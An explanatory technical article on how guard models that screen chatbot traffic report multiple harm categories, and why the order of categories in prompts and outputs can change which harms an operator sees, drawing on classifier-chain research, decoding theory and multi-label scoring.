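# Order dependence when guard models list several harm categories

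## What does a guard model write when it finds several harms?

A guard model is a language model that reads the messages people send to a chatbot, the chatbot's replies, or both, and reports whether they break a safety policy. Operators run it beside the main model. It is one kind of monitor, which is any automated checker whose output triggers blocking, routing, logging or human review. OpenAI's *introducing gpt oss safeguard* describes safety classifiers as a long-standing primary layer of defence that works alongside the main model's safety training.

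A guard model needs a policy to check text against. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) splits that policy into a taxonomy, which is the set of harm categories of interest, and guidelines that separate acceptable from unacceptable text within each category. This work began Meta's Llama Guard series of models. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system that blocks a request usually has to tell the user why. A harm category gives a reason, which the label "unsafe" alone does not. An operator might also want to use the categories to send a message about self-harm to one team and a leaked phone number to another.

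One text can easily fall into two harm categories. For example, the message "Sam Reed lives at 12 Mill Lane, and on Friday I will go there and beat Sam up" threatens an assault and publishes a private person's home address. Each harm would remain if the other were deleted from the message. Classification in which one item can have any number of labels, or none, is called multi-label classification.

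Taxonomies differ in how much overlap they allow. Ghosh and colleagues, who built the AEGIS2.0 dataset at NVIDIA, told their annotators to choose the fewest categories that fitted a text, but to use three or four where needed. One of their published samples, a question about mailing a bomb to a friend, is labelled as both weapons and criminal planning. In the original Llama Guard taxonomy, Criminal Planning applies only to text that fits none of the other harm types, so whether that label is correct depends by definition on the other categories.

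### One call to Llama Guard

To check the message about Sam Reed, the operator's software assembles one long prompt. The template for Llama Guard 4 in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* has the same four parts that Inan and colleagues gave the original model. It first gives the task of looking for unsafe content in the messages of one party, either the user or the AI agent. The taxonomy follows, between two tags in ordinary text. By default, its category codes run from S1 (Violent Crimes) to S14 (Code Interpreter Abuse), with Privacy at S7. The operator can supply the category titles alone or add a description under each, and can rewrite the descriptions or substitute other categories.

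After the taxonomy comes the conversation. If the user's message is the one under scrutiny, the operator leaves the agent's reply out. If the reply is under scrutiny, the operator includes both, since the user's message supplies context. The prompt ends with the output format: a first line that reads "safe" or "unsafe" and, in the unsafe case, a second line that lists the violated categories with commas between them. For the example, a correct answer would be:

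```
unsafe
S1,S7
```

The first line gives the verdict, and the second lists the set of categories, which must be written in some order. Meta's instructions do not specify which code should come first. The sample answer in its documentation, "S1,S2", follows the numbering, but "S7,S1" would also meet the stated requirements and would mean the same as "S1,S7".

### How the answer gets written

A language model writes those two lines one token at a time. Tokens are the units of its vocabulary and can be whole words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. The vocabulary of the Llama 3 models holds about 128,000 tokens, but a guard model needs very few of them. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, used this fact when they shrank a Llama Guard model to run on a mobile phone. They kept the output connections for just 20 tokens: "safe", "unsafe", the numbers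 1 to 14, a line break, the letter S, the comma and a marker that ends the turn.

With that vocabulary, the answer above takes eight tokens:

| Step | Token | What the step settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | the verdict |
| 2 | line break | format only |
| 3 | S | format only |
| 4 | 1 | the first category: Violent Crimes |
| 5 | , | that another category will follow |
| 6 | S | format only |
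| 7 | 7 | the second category: Privacy |
| 8 | end of turn | that the list is complete |

The model writes these tokens by autoregressive generation. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the whole prompt and all the tokens it has already written. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes a new set of probabilities for the step after. Write *x* for the prompt and *y*₁ to *y*₈ for the eight tokens. The probability of the complete answer is then a product of eight terms:

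P(*y*₁, …, *y*₈ | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*₈ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*₇)

The seventh term is the one to notice. It gives the probability of writing "7" in a text that already contains "S1".

One way to choose each token is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and never goes back to change an earlier choice. It suits guard models because the same input should always give the same answer. Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, an NVIDIA guard model, can also write a comma-separated list. NVIDIA's example code for it turns off random sampling, which amounts to greedy decoding. A second example, for use with a server, leaves sampling on but restricts it so much that the model nearly always picks the most probable token.

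An example with invented probabilities shows how greedy decoding can leave a category off the list. At step 4, Violent Crimes and Privacy both apply, but only one of them can occupy the position. If "1" has a probability of 0.60 and "7" has 0.35, greedy decoding writes "1". At step 5, the main candidates are a comma, which commits the model to a further category, and the end marker. If the comma has a probability of 0.45 and the end marker 0.55, the answer stops at "S1" and the operator isn't told about the address.

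The model never writes "S7: no" in such an answer. It marks Privacy as absent only by ending the list, which also marks every other unlisted category as absent. An operator who sees only "S1" therefore cannot tell whether the model would have rejected an unlisted category outright or gave it only slightly less probability than the end marker.

If the model had written "7" at step 4, its output would already list Privacy at step 5, and the next choice would be whether to add Violent Crimes. The message and policy would be the same, but the text before that choice would differ. Order dependence is the possibility that this difference changes which categories the operator sees.

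### The same information as JSON

Other guard models wrap their findings differently. The models that Ghosh and colleagues trained on AEGIS2.0 write JSON, a common text format in which every value has a named field. Their sample answer reads:

```
{"User Safety": "safe", "Response Safety": "unsafe",
 "Safety Categories": "Violence, Threat"}
```

This answer has a verdict on the user's message, a verdict on the reply, and then a list of harm categories. The model omits the second verdict if there is no reply to judge, and omits the list if everything is safe. For the message about Sam Reed, which has no reply, it should write "unsafe" as the first verdict and then list PII/Privacy and Threat. PII is personally identifiable information, which in this taxonomy includes addresses.

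The model generates the JSON from left to right, just as Llama Guard generates its two lines. When it writes each category, the text already contains one or two verdicts and any earlier categories. Both verdicts share a single list of categories, so if both are "unsafe", the answer doesn't show whether a given category came from the user's message, the reply or both.

A smaller difference is that the sample answer from Ghosh and colleagues gives category names in full, although their prompt numbers the categories, up to S23 in the longest version. The model may therefore need several tokens instead of one to identify a category. Their taxonomy contains both "Sexual" and "Sexual (minor)", so the first word doesn't show which of these two very different findings the model is reporting.

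Guard models have kept the list format through several generations. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* keeps the AEGIS2.0 JSON fields, while Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety writes labelled lines and adds the categories only if the operator requests them. The guard model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) writes a safety line, which allows "controversial" as a middle verdict, and then a line of category names. When it checks a reply, it adds a third line on whether the reply was a refusal, so it makes that judgement with the categories already in its context. Some guard models write no list. *SalamahBench* (2026) describes classifiers that label a reply token by token as the main model produces it, and Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) treats moderation as answering a question about a stated policy.

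### Three things that can change places

"The order of the categories" can refer to three different things in a call like this. Prompt order is the order in which the instructions describe the categories. The codes are the names attached to those descriptions. Output order is the order in which the model writes its category decisions. An operator or an experimenter can change each one while holding the other two fixed, as the example shows:

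| Change | Prompt | Correct answer for the example |
|---|---|---|
| None | S1: Violent Crimes … S7: Privacy | S1,S7 |
| Prompt order | S7: Privacy … S1: Violent Crimes | S1,S7 |
| Codes | S7: Violent Crimes … S1: Privacy | S7,S1 |
| Output order | S1: Violent Crimes … S7: Privacy | S7,S1 |

The last two rows both have "S7,S1" in the answer column, but the meaning differs. Violent Crimes still comes first when the codes are exchanged, whereas Privacy comes first when only the output order is changed.

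Each change could affect the model in a different way. Moving a description to another place in a long prompt may change how much the model uses it. Exchanging codes tests whether the model relies on the description in the prompt or on an association from training, such as a habit of writing S1 for anything violent. Inan and colleagues shuffled the category indices between training examples to guard against such habits. Changing the output order changes what the model has already written when it makes the later decisions, as in the eight-token example.

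Llama Guard writes its verdict before any category code, so the order of the codes it then lists cannot change the verdict within the same call. The order of the categories in the prompt and the codes chosen for them still can, because the model reads both before it writes the verdict.

A category's position in the prompt, its number and its place in the model's output tend to change together. Someone who moves Privacy to the top of the list will probably also renumber it S1, and a model that tends to report categories in prompt order will then write it first. If the findings change, any of the three could be responsible. Switching between guard models has a similar effect, even when nobody intends to change the order. Meta's default list puts Violent Crimes (S1) ahead of Privacy (S7), whereas the AEGIS2.0 list puts PII/Privacy (S9) ahead of Threat (S11), so the two taxonomies list the two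 harms in the message about Sam Reed in opposite orders.

### Scoring a list of categories

Researchers use several measures for multi-label answers, and these can give very different scores to the same mistake. Suppose there are fourteen categories, the correct answer is "S1,S7", and the model writes only "S1".

Exact match, also called subset accuracy, counts an item as correct only if every label is right, so this answer scores zero. Hamming loss is the share of individual label decisions that are wrong. Here it is one in fourteen, or about 7%, which sounds like a good result. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported categories that are correct) and recall (the share of correct categories that the model reported). With a precision of 1 and a recall of one half, the F1 for this answer is about 0.67. Over a whole dataset, researchers either pool all label decisions before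 computing F1 (micro-F1) or compute F1 for each category and average the results (macro-F1). Macro-F1 gives a rare category as much weight as a common one.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen violating item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Calculating it requires a graded score, which a written list of categories does not contain. Inan and colleagues used the probability of the first token as the score for the verdict.

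All the measures that compare sets of labels correctly treat "S1,S7" and "S7,S1" as the same answer, since both report the same harms. However, published scores for guard models often measure only the verdict. For example, the benchmark tables in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* give F1 for separating safe from unsafe text. Such a score does not penalize a model for failing to report the address in the Sam Reed message, because "unsafe" is still correct.

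## Why can order change the answer when probability theory says it should not?

A guard model that writes Violent Crimes before Privacy decides on Privacy with Violent Crimes already on the page. In theory this should be harmless. Let *y*₁ to *y*ₘ now stand for yes-or-no decisions on *m* categories, instead of tokens, and let *x* be the prompt as before. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a complete set of decisions into one term per category:

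P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₘ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁)

Each term is a ratio. For example, P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) is P(*y*₁, *y*₂ | *x*) divided by P(*y*₁ | *x*). When we multiply the terms, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, leaving only the probability of the complete set. This works however the categories are numbered, so every order gives the same product. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives this proof for sequences of tokens.

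Two categories are enough to try it out. Take a vaguer message than the one about Sam Reed: it names Sam's street but no house number, and hopes that somebody will teach Sam a lesson. Let A be Violent Crimes and B be Privacy, and suppose that careful annotators would divide as follows:

| Correct set | Probability |
|---|---|
| A only | 0.31 |
| B only | 0.29 |
| A and B | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.15 |

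The marginal probability of a category is the total probability that it applies, whether or not others also apply. For A it is 0.31 + 0.25 = 0.56, and for B it is 0.54. If A applies, B applies with probability 0.25 / 0.56 = 0.446. If B applies, A applies with probability 0.25 / 0.54 = 0.463. The probability that both apply is therefore the same in either order, 0.56 × 0.446 = 0.25 starting with A and 0.54 × 0.463 = 0.25 starting with B.

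The operator, however, sees only one set of categories, not the probabilities. That set can depend on the order because of how the software picks it or how the model learned its probabilities. It can also do so because the model saw correct labels in training but has only its own guesses once deployed.

### Greedy decoding

Suppose the model has learned the table perfectly and predicts A first. Greedy decoding accepts A, which has a probability of 0.56, then rejects B, which has a probability of 0.446 given A, so the answer is A alone. If the model predicts B first, greedy decoding accepts B at 0.54 and rejects A at 0.463 given B, so the answer is B alone. A third procedure ignores order and accepts every category whose marginal probability exceeds one half, so it reports both A and B.

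One set of correct probabilities therefore produces three different reports. The verdict stays the same because the probability that the message is unsafe is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 in all three.

The answer "A only" has a probability of 0.31 in either order, but that is the product of different step probabilities. With A first, the model accepts A at 0.56 and then rejects B at 0.554, and greedy decoding takes both steps because each is more likely than its alternative. With B first, the model would have to reject B at 0.46 and then accept A at 0.674. Greedy decoding accepts B instead, so it never reaches the second step of that answer. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (Yao, 2026) generalises this point: under some simplifying assumptions, when the product of the step probabilities is fixed, greedy decoding is most likely to recover a given answer if all its steps are equally probable.

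The loss in the example is small because B alone is nearly as probable as A alone, but it can be much larger. *An Analysis of Chaining in Multi-Label Classification* (Dembczyński, Waegeman and Hüllermeier, 2012) proves that even with perfect probabilities, greedy decoding can pick a set that is less probable than the best set by up to 1/2 − 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of categories. This limit is 0.25 for two categories and almost 0.5 for fourteen. *Classifier Chains* (Read, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2021) gives a milder case with three labels, in which greedy decoding picks a set with probability 0.268 and misses one with probability 0.288.

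Choosing a better order doesn't always help. With two categories, greedy decoding finds the most probable set in at least one order, but with three, it may miss that set in every order. Suppose "no category" has probability 0.22, each of the three possible pairs has 0.20, and all three together have 0.18. Every category then has a marginal probability of 0.58. Greedy decoding therefore accepts whichever category comes first and can no longer return "no category", the most probable answer.

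Dembczyński and colleagues also note two situations in which greedy decoding with perfect probabilities is safe. The first is when some set of categories has a probability of at least one half. For the original message about Sam Reed, with its full address and explicit threat, "both" might have a probability of 0.95, and either order would find it. The second is when the categories are independent given the text. If A and B were independent in the example, the probability of both would be 0.56 × 0.54 = 0.302, and greedy decoding would report both in either order. I therefore expect greedy decoding to cause trouble mainly on ambiguous texts.

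### One model, two sets of probabilities

So far we have assumed that the model's probabilities are perfect. A language model that always writes its decisions in one order defines a single joint distribution through the product of its conditional probabilities, as *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025) explains. In the other order, the same model computes different conditional probabilities from different contexts, and its construction does not guarantee the same product.

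Suppose the model matches the table with A first, but with B first it gives A a probability of 0.60 after B, instead of 0.463. The probability of both is then 0.54 × 0.60 = 0.324. This makes "both" the most probable set with B first, ahead of "A only" at 0.31, while "A only" is still the most probable with A first. A more thorough search than greedy decoding cannot fix this, because the most probable set depends on the order.

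Decoding order would not matter to a model that had learned the distribution perfectly, but models are imperfect and datasets are finite (*σ-GPTs*, 2024). *CONTESTS* (Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend, 2024) computed the probability of two neighbouring words by filling in the left word first, and then again by filling in the right word first. The two results differed systematically in one direction for all 18 language models on Wikipedia text, and for 16 of the 18 on news articles. The other two may still be inconsistent on news articles, because the test misses differences that balance out. Eleven of the models normally write from left to right and needed an instruction to fill a gap, so the unfamiliar task may explain some of their inconsistency.

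Yao avoided that problem by using LLaDA-2.1-mini, a model that learns to fill in hidden tokens in any order, and scored the same continuations of 1,000 texts in several orders. The average log-probability per token ranged from −3.00 in left-to-right order to −3.49 in an order that takes the least expected tokens first. The probability per token therefore differed by a factor of about 1.6, although only someone who already knows the text could use the worst order.

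Training a separate model for each order doesn't remove the differences either. Luo and colleagues trained 27 GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers, with the tokens in forward, backward or scrambled order. The forward and backward models largely agreed, though the forward models did slightly but consistently better. The scrambled models predicted the text much worse. One reason, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), is that some orders are harder to learn than others, even though all are valid. Scrambling also destroys grammar, which a list of categories doesn't have, so the gap for guard models could be far smaller.

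The closest of these experiments to a guard model's task is a pilot by Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*. Kang asked a small Qwen3 chat model pairs of yes-or-no questions in both orders, keeping the first answer in the conversation. When the model judged the items directly, its answers were almost certain for 17 of 18 pairs, yet some of them flipped with the order. Greedy decoding cannot explain these flips, because a single joint distribution cannot make one pair of answers almost certain in one order and a different pair almost certain in the other. Kang also found that the choice of labels for "yes" and "no" changed several results, so the pilot is weak evidence of how common the flips are.

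### Correct labels in training, guesses in use

A classifier chain is a series of yes/no classifiers, each of which receives the earlier labels as extra inputs. In training, those inputs are the annotators' labels, but in use they are the earlier classifiers' guesses. *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification* (Senge, del Coz and Hüllermeier, 2019) analyses this mismatch. It also arises when developers fine-tune a language model in the usual way, since the model learns to predict each token from the correct earlier tokens.

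In the example, the Privacy step learns in training that B applies in 44.6% of such cases when A truly applies and in 65.9% when it doesn't. In use, the step receives "A" only because the model guessed A from the same text. That guess adds no information to the text, so the probability of B should still be 54%. The Privacy step instead uses 44.6%, as if A were known to apply.

If the correct answer is B alone, this costs two errors. The model reports a violent crime that isn't there, and then drops the privacy violation that it would have reported had it rejected A. With B first, it would have got both categories right. (If the correct answer is A alone, B first is the order that produces two errors.)

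Error propagation occurs when a wrong early label causes further wrong labels. Senge and colleagues illustrate how the risk grows with the length of the chain. If each step errs independently with probability ε, the *j*th step receives entirely correct inputs with probability (1 − ε)ʲ⁻¹. At an error rate of 5%, the fourteenth category would have entirely correct inputs only 51% of the time. Senge and colleagues expect real chains to do worse, because a step with wrong inputs is more likely to err.

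### Lists that omit absent categories

Llama Guard lists only the violated categories. Suppose a model has learned to write such lists perfectly and always puts category A before category B. It outputs "A" with probability 0.31, "A,B" with probability 0.25, "B" with probability 0.29 and an empty list with probability 0.15.

The first code is A with probability 0.56 and B with probability only 0.29, because a sorted list that starts with B cannot include A. Greedy decoding therefore writes A, then stops because the probability of B after A is only 0.446. If the model sorted its lists the other way, B would come first with probability 0.54 and greedy decoding would stop at "B".

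This makes the probabilities in a list easy to misread. For example, B's probability of 0.29 in first place is much lower than its marginal probability of 0.54. Likewise, if an experimenter inserts B at the start of the list and A disappears, this may show only that the model sorts its lists.

Other models write categories in varying orders. The probability of a set is then the sum of the probabilities of all its orderings:

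P({A, B} | *x*) = P("A,B" | *x*) + P("B,A" | *x*)

If the model splits the 0.25 probability of listing both categories equally between the two orderings, each ordering gets 0.125. The list then starts with A with probability 0.31 + 0.125 = 0.435, and given that A is first, B follows with probability 0.125 / 0.435 = 0.287. This is well below 0.446 because half of the lists that contain both categories start with B.

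Greedy decoding can miss a set that has a clear majority of the probability. Suppose "both" has probability 0.60, split equally between the orders "A, B" and "B, A", and "A only" has 0.40. The model writes A first with probability 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70, so greedy decoding picks A. The list then ends with probability 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.57, so decoding stops there and the operator sees only A.

Two categories can be listed in two orders, and six can be listed in 720. *Adapting RNN Sequence Prediction Model to Multi-label Set Prediction* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained on the probability of a set, summed over all its orderings. In one example, a news article's correct set of six topics had a total probability of 0.161, while the most probable single sequence had a probability of only 0.0236 and contained just four of the six topics. *Open Vocabulary Extreme Classification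 Using Generative Models* (Simig, Petroni and colleagues, 2022) describes a related difficulty, which is that a model that writes lists gives the probability of the next label given the earlier ones and so provides no simple score for a label on its own.

### Which answer is best?

Part of the disagreement between "A", "B" and "A and B" concerns the goal. The table of probabilities gives the expected result of each possible answer under exact match (all or nothing) and Hamming loss (the share of wrong decisions):

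| Answer | Probability of an exact match | Expected Hamming loss |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| B only | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| A and B | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Neither | 0.15 | 0.55 |

"A only" is best for exact match because it is the most probable set. "A and B" is best for Hamming loss because each category individually is more likely than not to apply. Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues prove both rules in general in *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification* (2012). The marginal probabilities are enough for Hamming loss even if the categories depend on one another, as *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) also notes. Exact match requires information about combinations of categories.

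Dembczyński and colleagues show that when the number of categories, *m*, is more than three, the most probable set can have an expected Hamming loss up to (*m* − 2)/(*m* + 2) above the minimum. For fourteen categories, that is 0.75.

Hamming loss is closer to the goal of an operator who sends each category to a different team, because the privacy team needs the address whether or not the violence label is correct. For that operator, "A only" is a poor answer even though it is the most probable set. "B only" is not the best answer by either measure, and a model outputs it only because B came first.

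### When one category should affect another

Using an earlier label can still be correct, because real harms occur together and some policies build in dependence, as the original Llama Guard taxonomy did for Criminal Planning. In the example, annotators choose both categories less often (0.25) than they would if the choices were independent (0.302). An instruction to use as few categories as possible, like the one Ghosh and colleagues gave their annotators, could produce that pattern.

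Ignoring dependence between categories can make a guard model miss unsafe text. Suppose a text certainly violates exactly one of three categories, and each is equally likely. Each category then has a marginal probability of one third, so a threshold of one half would report no category even though the text is unsafe.

Categories that often occur together in a dataset can still be independent once the text is known. Dembczyński and colleagues use "marginal dependence" for dependence across the dataset and "conditional dependence" for dependence that remains once the text is known. For example, threats and home addresses may often appear in the same messages, but if a message plainly contains a full address, finding a threat in it should not change the Privacy decision.

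Legitimate dependence also has to be symmetric. The chain rule requires accepting A to multiply the probability of B by the same factor that accepting B multiplies the probability of A. In the example, both factors are 0.83 (0.446 / 0.54 for B and 0.463 / 0.56 for A). The inconsistent model described earlier breaks this rule because accepting A makes B less likely, but accepting B raises the probability of A from 0.56 to 0.60. The two effects cannot both reflect the same relation between the harms, so at least one is an artefact of the order.

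Qin and colleagues give an example of how a fixed output order can create a misleading association. In their training data from the *Guardian*, the tag "Exhibition" appeared with "Tate Modern" 22 times and with "Tate Britain" 12 times. When they sorted the tags by frequency, "Tate Modern" came immediately after "Exhibition" 19 times and "Tate Britain" only 3 times. Sorting thus raised the ratio from about 2:1 to about 6:1. A network trained on the sorted lists tagged an article about Tate Britain with "Tate Modern".

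## What did research on classifier chains establish?

The suspicion that category order matters in guard models comes from research on classifier chains. Read, Pfahringer, Holmes and Frank introduced chains in 2009, and many researchers have since measured how label order affects them. These later studies used small classifiers and standard data sets, so their results show how order can matter but give little indication of how much it matters in a guard model.

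### Independent classifiers, chains and ensembles

The usual baseline is binary relevance, which trains a separate yes/no classifier for each label. For Violent Crimes, Privacy and Self-Harm, a developer would train three classifiers on the same texts. No classifier receives another's answer, so the order in which they run has no effect.

A chain also has one classifier per label, but it links them. With the categories in the order just given, the developer trains:

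1. the Violent Crimes classifier on the text alone;
2. the Privacy classifier on the text and the annotators' label for Violent Crimes, which is an extra input of 0 or 1;
3. the Self-Harm classifier on the text and the annotators' labels for both earlier categories.

On a new text, each classifier uses the earlier classifiers' answers instead of the annotators' labels. Each classifier runs once, in order, which is greedy decoding applied to yes/no decisions.

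Liu and Tsang point out in *On the Optimality of Classifier Chain for Multi-label Classification* that each label order produces different training sets and therefore different classifiers. A developer who wants to move Privacy to the front has to retrain the chain.

A good order is hard to know in advance, so Read and colleagues also proposed an ensemble of chains. Each chain gets a random order and a random sample of the training data, and the chains then vote on each label. This makes the result less dependent on any one order, but multiplies the computation by the number of chains.

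Voting can still give odd results. For the vague message from the previous section, greedy decoding reports only whichever of Violent Crimes and Privacy comes first. If half of the chains use each order, each category gets half of the votes. A rule that accepts a label with at least half of the votes reports both. The rule in *Dynamic classifier chains for multi-label learning* (Trajdos and Kurzynski, 2017) requires more than half and would report neither, although the message is unsafe with a probability of 0.85.

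### Do chains beat independent classifiers?

They do mainly on exact match. Trajdos and Kurzynski compared ensembles of 20 chains with ensembles of independent classifiers on 30 data sets, using four types of base classifier (the kind of yes/no classifier from which a chain is built). They ranked the resulting eight methods on each data set, with 1 as the best rank, and averaged the ranks:

| Base classifier | Exact match, independent | Exact match, chains | Hamming loss, independent | Hamming loss, chains |
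|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 5.50 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.03 |
| Support vector machine | 3.30 | 2.25 | 2.81 | 3.03 |
| Naive Bayes | 5.17 | 4.16 | 4.72 | 4.63 |
| Nearest neighbours | 5.88 | 4.75 | 5.38 | 5.47 |

Chains had the better average rank on exact match with every base classifier, and the difference was statistically significant for all but nearest neighbours. Chaining made almost no difference to Hamming loss. This fits the theory in the previous section. The choice of base classifier often mattered more than chaining. Independent support vector machines ranked above chains built from any other base classifier on both measures.

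In their review, Read and colleagues nevertheless report that chains often improve individual labels too. They attribute this to earlier labels, which can act as extra features. Suppose a text has two properties, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1. The label OR applies if at least one property is present, and the label XOR applies if exactly one is. Logistic regression, which separates the two classes with a straight boundary, can learn OR but not XOR. If it also receives the OR label, it can compute XOR as 2 × OR − *x*₁ − *x*₂. A chain with OR first therefore gets both labels right, while a chain with XOR first gets XOR wrong. A decision tree can learn both labels in either order, so the order matters here only because logistic regression can't learn XOR from the two properties alone.

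Simulations by Touw and van de Velden (2024), in *Classifier Chain Networks for Multi-Label Classification*, help to separate this benefit from real dependence between labels. They trained on 200 artificial examples with three input variables, tested on 1,000 more, and repeated each simulation 200 times:

| Simulation | Exact match, independent | Exact match, chain | Hamming loss, independent | Hamming loss, chain |
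|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong links, 3 labels | 36.9% | 39.4% | 0.291 | 0.277 |
| Weak links, 3 labels | 63.4% | 63.4% | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Chain in reverse order, 6 labels | 10.8% | 10.4% | 0.340 | 0.345 |
| Each label drawn before the next, 6 labels | 7.8% | 32.3% | 0.377 | 0.345 |

In the first three simulations, Touw and van de Velden computed the probabilities of all the labels before drawing any of them. Given the inputs, one label therefore carried no information about the others, and an earlier label could help only as an extra feature. This improved the chain's results by at most 2.5 percentage points. In the last simulation, each label drawn changed the probabilities of the later ones, so the labels were conditionally dependent. In that simulation, the chain got about four times as many exact matches as the independent classifiers.

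With the order reversed, the chain did slightly worse than the independent classifiers. Touw and van de Velden warn that a researcher who tries only a bad order could wrongly conclude that the labels hardly depend on each other. However, the reversed simulation has no exact counterpart in the correct order, so the table doesn't show how much reversing the order hurt performance.

### Searching more than one path

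The original chain follows a single path of yes/no decisions. In 2010, Dembczyński, Cheng and Hüllermeier proposed probabilistic classifier chains, which use the same training but require each classifier to give a probability. The software can then multiply the probabilities along every path and return the most probable set of labels.

A taxonomy of *m* labels has 2ᵐ possible label sets, which is 16,384 for 14 categories and about 4.2 million for 22. Liu and Tsang left probabilistic chains out of their comparison because the chains took more than a week to run on most of the data sets. Greedy decoding avoids these long run times but can return a less probable set, as the previous section showed.

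Beam search lies between greedy decoding and a complete search. At each label, it extends the partial sets it has kept with "yes" and "no", then keeps the *b* most probable results. A beam of one is greedy decoding, and a beam wide enough to keep every set is a complete search. For 14 categories, a beam of two runs a classifier 27 times, compared with 14 times for greedy decoding and 16,383 times for a complete search. On the vague message, a beam of two finds the most probable set, "Violent Crimes only", whichever category comes first.

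Beam search can remove only the order effects caused by greedy choices, not those caused by inconsistent probabilities. Read and colleagues note that probabilistic chains can serve goals other than exact match. To minimise Hamming loss, for example, the software would use each label's marginal probability.

### How errors spread along a chain

In *On the Problem of Error Propagation in Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification*, Senge, del Coz and Hüllermeier (2013) ran two experiments to test whether the mismatch between training and use makes errors spread.

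For the first, they trained chains in 500 random orders on three real data sets with six to ten labels. At each position in the chain, they compared the classifier's error rate with that of an independent classifier for the same label. Each label appeared at every position in many of the orders, so the worse averages at late positions were not merely due to difficult labels coming last.

On two data sets, the chain did worse than independent classifiers from the start, and the gap grew with position. On the third, it did better at the first few positions and then fell behind. The effect was moderate. The chart's scale goes up to a relative increase in errors of about 12%, which would raise an error rate of 20% to about 22.4%.

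In the other experiment, Senge and colleagues used artificial data, which let them vary the number of labels from 5 to 25 and how similar the labels were. Each example was a point in a circle, and each label applied on one side of a straight line. All labels shared one line in the high-dependence condition and had different lines in the low-dependence condition. They then flipped each label with a probability of 10%, trained on 50 examples and tested on 1,000.

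When dependence between labels was low, the chain was already worse than independent classifiers at five labels. When dependence was high, the chain was better for small and moderate numbers of labels but lost this advantage beyond about 15. Senge and colleagues argue that both outcomes require dependence, because a classifier will mostly ignore earlier labels that are uninformative.

The label flips in this design were independent, so once a point's position is known, its labels carry no information about one another. A classifier with perfect probabilities would ignore the earlier labels in both conditions. The chain's gains and losses must therefore come from imperfect learning from 50 examples, so the limit of 15 labels is a poor guide to other systems. Senge and colleagues also expected less accurate classifiers to spread more errors, but they kept the flip rate at 10% and did not vary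 accuracy separately.

### Training on guesses

In *Rectifying Classifier Chains*, Senge and colleagues proposed a fix called nested stacking. Each classifier still receives the earlier labels as input, but during training these are predicted labels instead of the annotators' labels, so the classifier can learn how much to rely on them.

On the vague message, an ideal Privacy classifier trained this way would keep the probability of Privacy at 54% after the chain guessed Violent Crimes, instead of lowering it to 44.6%. The chain would then report both categories, which is the best answer for Hamming loss but not for exact match.

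The results on 11 real data sets show the same trade-off. Nested stacking had a significantly lower Hamming loss than the ordinary chain on eight of them. The largest relative gain was on a set of emails with 53 labels, where the loss fell about 15%, from 0.123 to 0.105. But on exact match, the ordinary chain was significantly better on six data sets and nested stacking on only one. On a set of images with five labels, nested stacking lowered the Hamming loss from 0.210 to 0.196, but exact matches fell from 41% to 35%.

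The ordinary chain can therefore be the better choice if a prediction counts only when the whole set of labels is correct. The results favour nested stacking for an operator who sends each category to a different team, especially when there are many labels or accuracy is low.

Senge and colleagues also tried a simpler correction. If a chain predicts a combination of labels that never occurs in the training data, the correction replaces it with the most similar combination that does. This significantly improved the exact-match score of nested stacking on all 11 data sets. On a set of medical texts with 45 labels, it raised the ordinary chain's exact matches from 41% to 50%. The drawback for a guard model would be that it could never output a combination of harms absent from its training data.

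Touw and van de Velden built a network that passes probabilities along the chain instead of yes/no answers. They trained all its classifiers together, so that training took account of how an early answer affects the later ones. In the simulation with strong links, the network reduced Hamming loss from the ordinary chain's 0.277 to 0.251, and from 0.345 to 0.329 with the order reversed. But when each label depended on the outcome of the earlier ones, the network did worse, with 25.5% exact matches against the chain's 32.3%.

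### Is a better order worth looking for?

Results on Emotions, a small data set with 593 examples and six labels, give an idea of how much order can matter. Six labels allow 720 orders, and Read and colleagues plot results for 45 of them. They score each chain with the Jaccard index, the number of labels in both the predicted and correct sets divided by the number in at least one of them. The index ranges from 0.52 to 0.57 across the six orders whose scores they list.

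In one case, swapping only the last two labels raised the index from 0.52 to 0.54. The accuracy of one of those labels rose from 82% to 86% when it no longer received the other's answer as an input. With so few examples, chance could explain part of a difference this small. An ensemble of all 45 chains had a middling score, between those of the best and worst single orders, so voting protected against a bad order but did not match a good one.

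Read and colleagues found no consensus that putting the easiest labels first works, though it is commonly suggested as a way to let fewer errors into the chain, because a label that is hard to predict may still be a useful input for others. Measuring which labels depend on each other doesn't settle the order either, since it can show that two labels belong together but not which should come first.

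Liu and Tsang derived an upper limit on a chain's expected error. The limit falls as the sum of 1/margin² over all labels falls, where a label's margin measures how clearly its classifier separates "yes" from "no". They then looked for the order with the smallest sum. Their dynamic-programming method builds orders one label at a time and keeps only the best partial order for each length and last label. They call the final order globally optimal, but a discarded partial order could have led to larger margins later. A greedy version, which needs less computation, always adds the label with the largest margin next.

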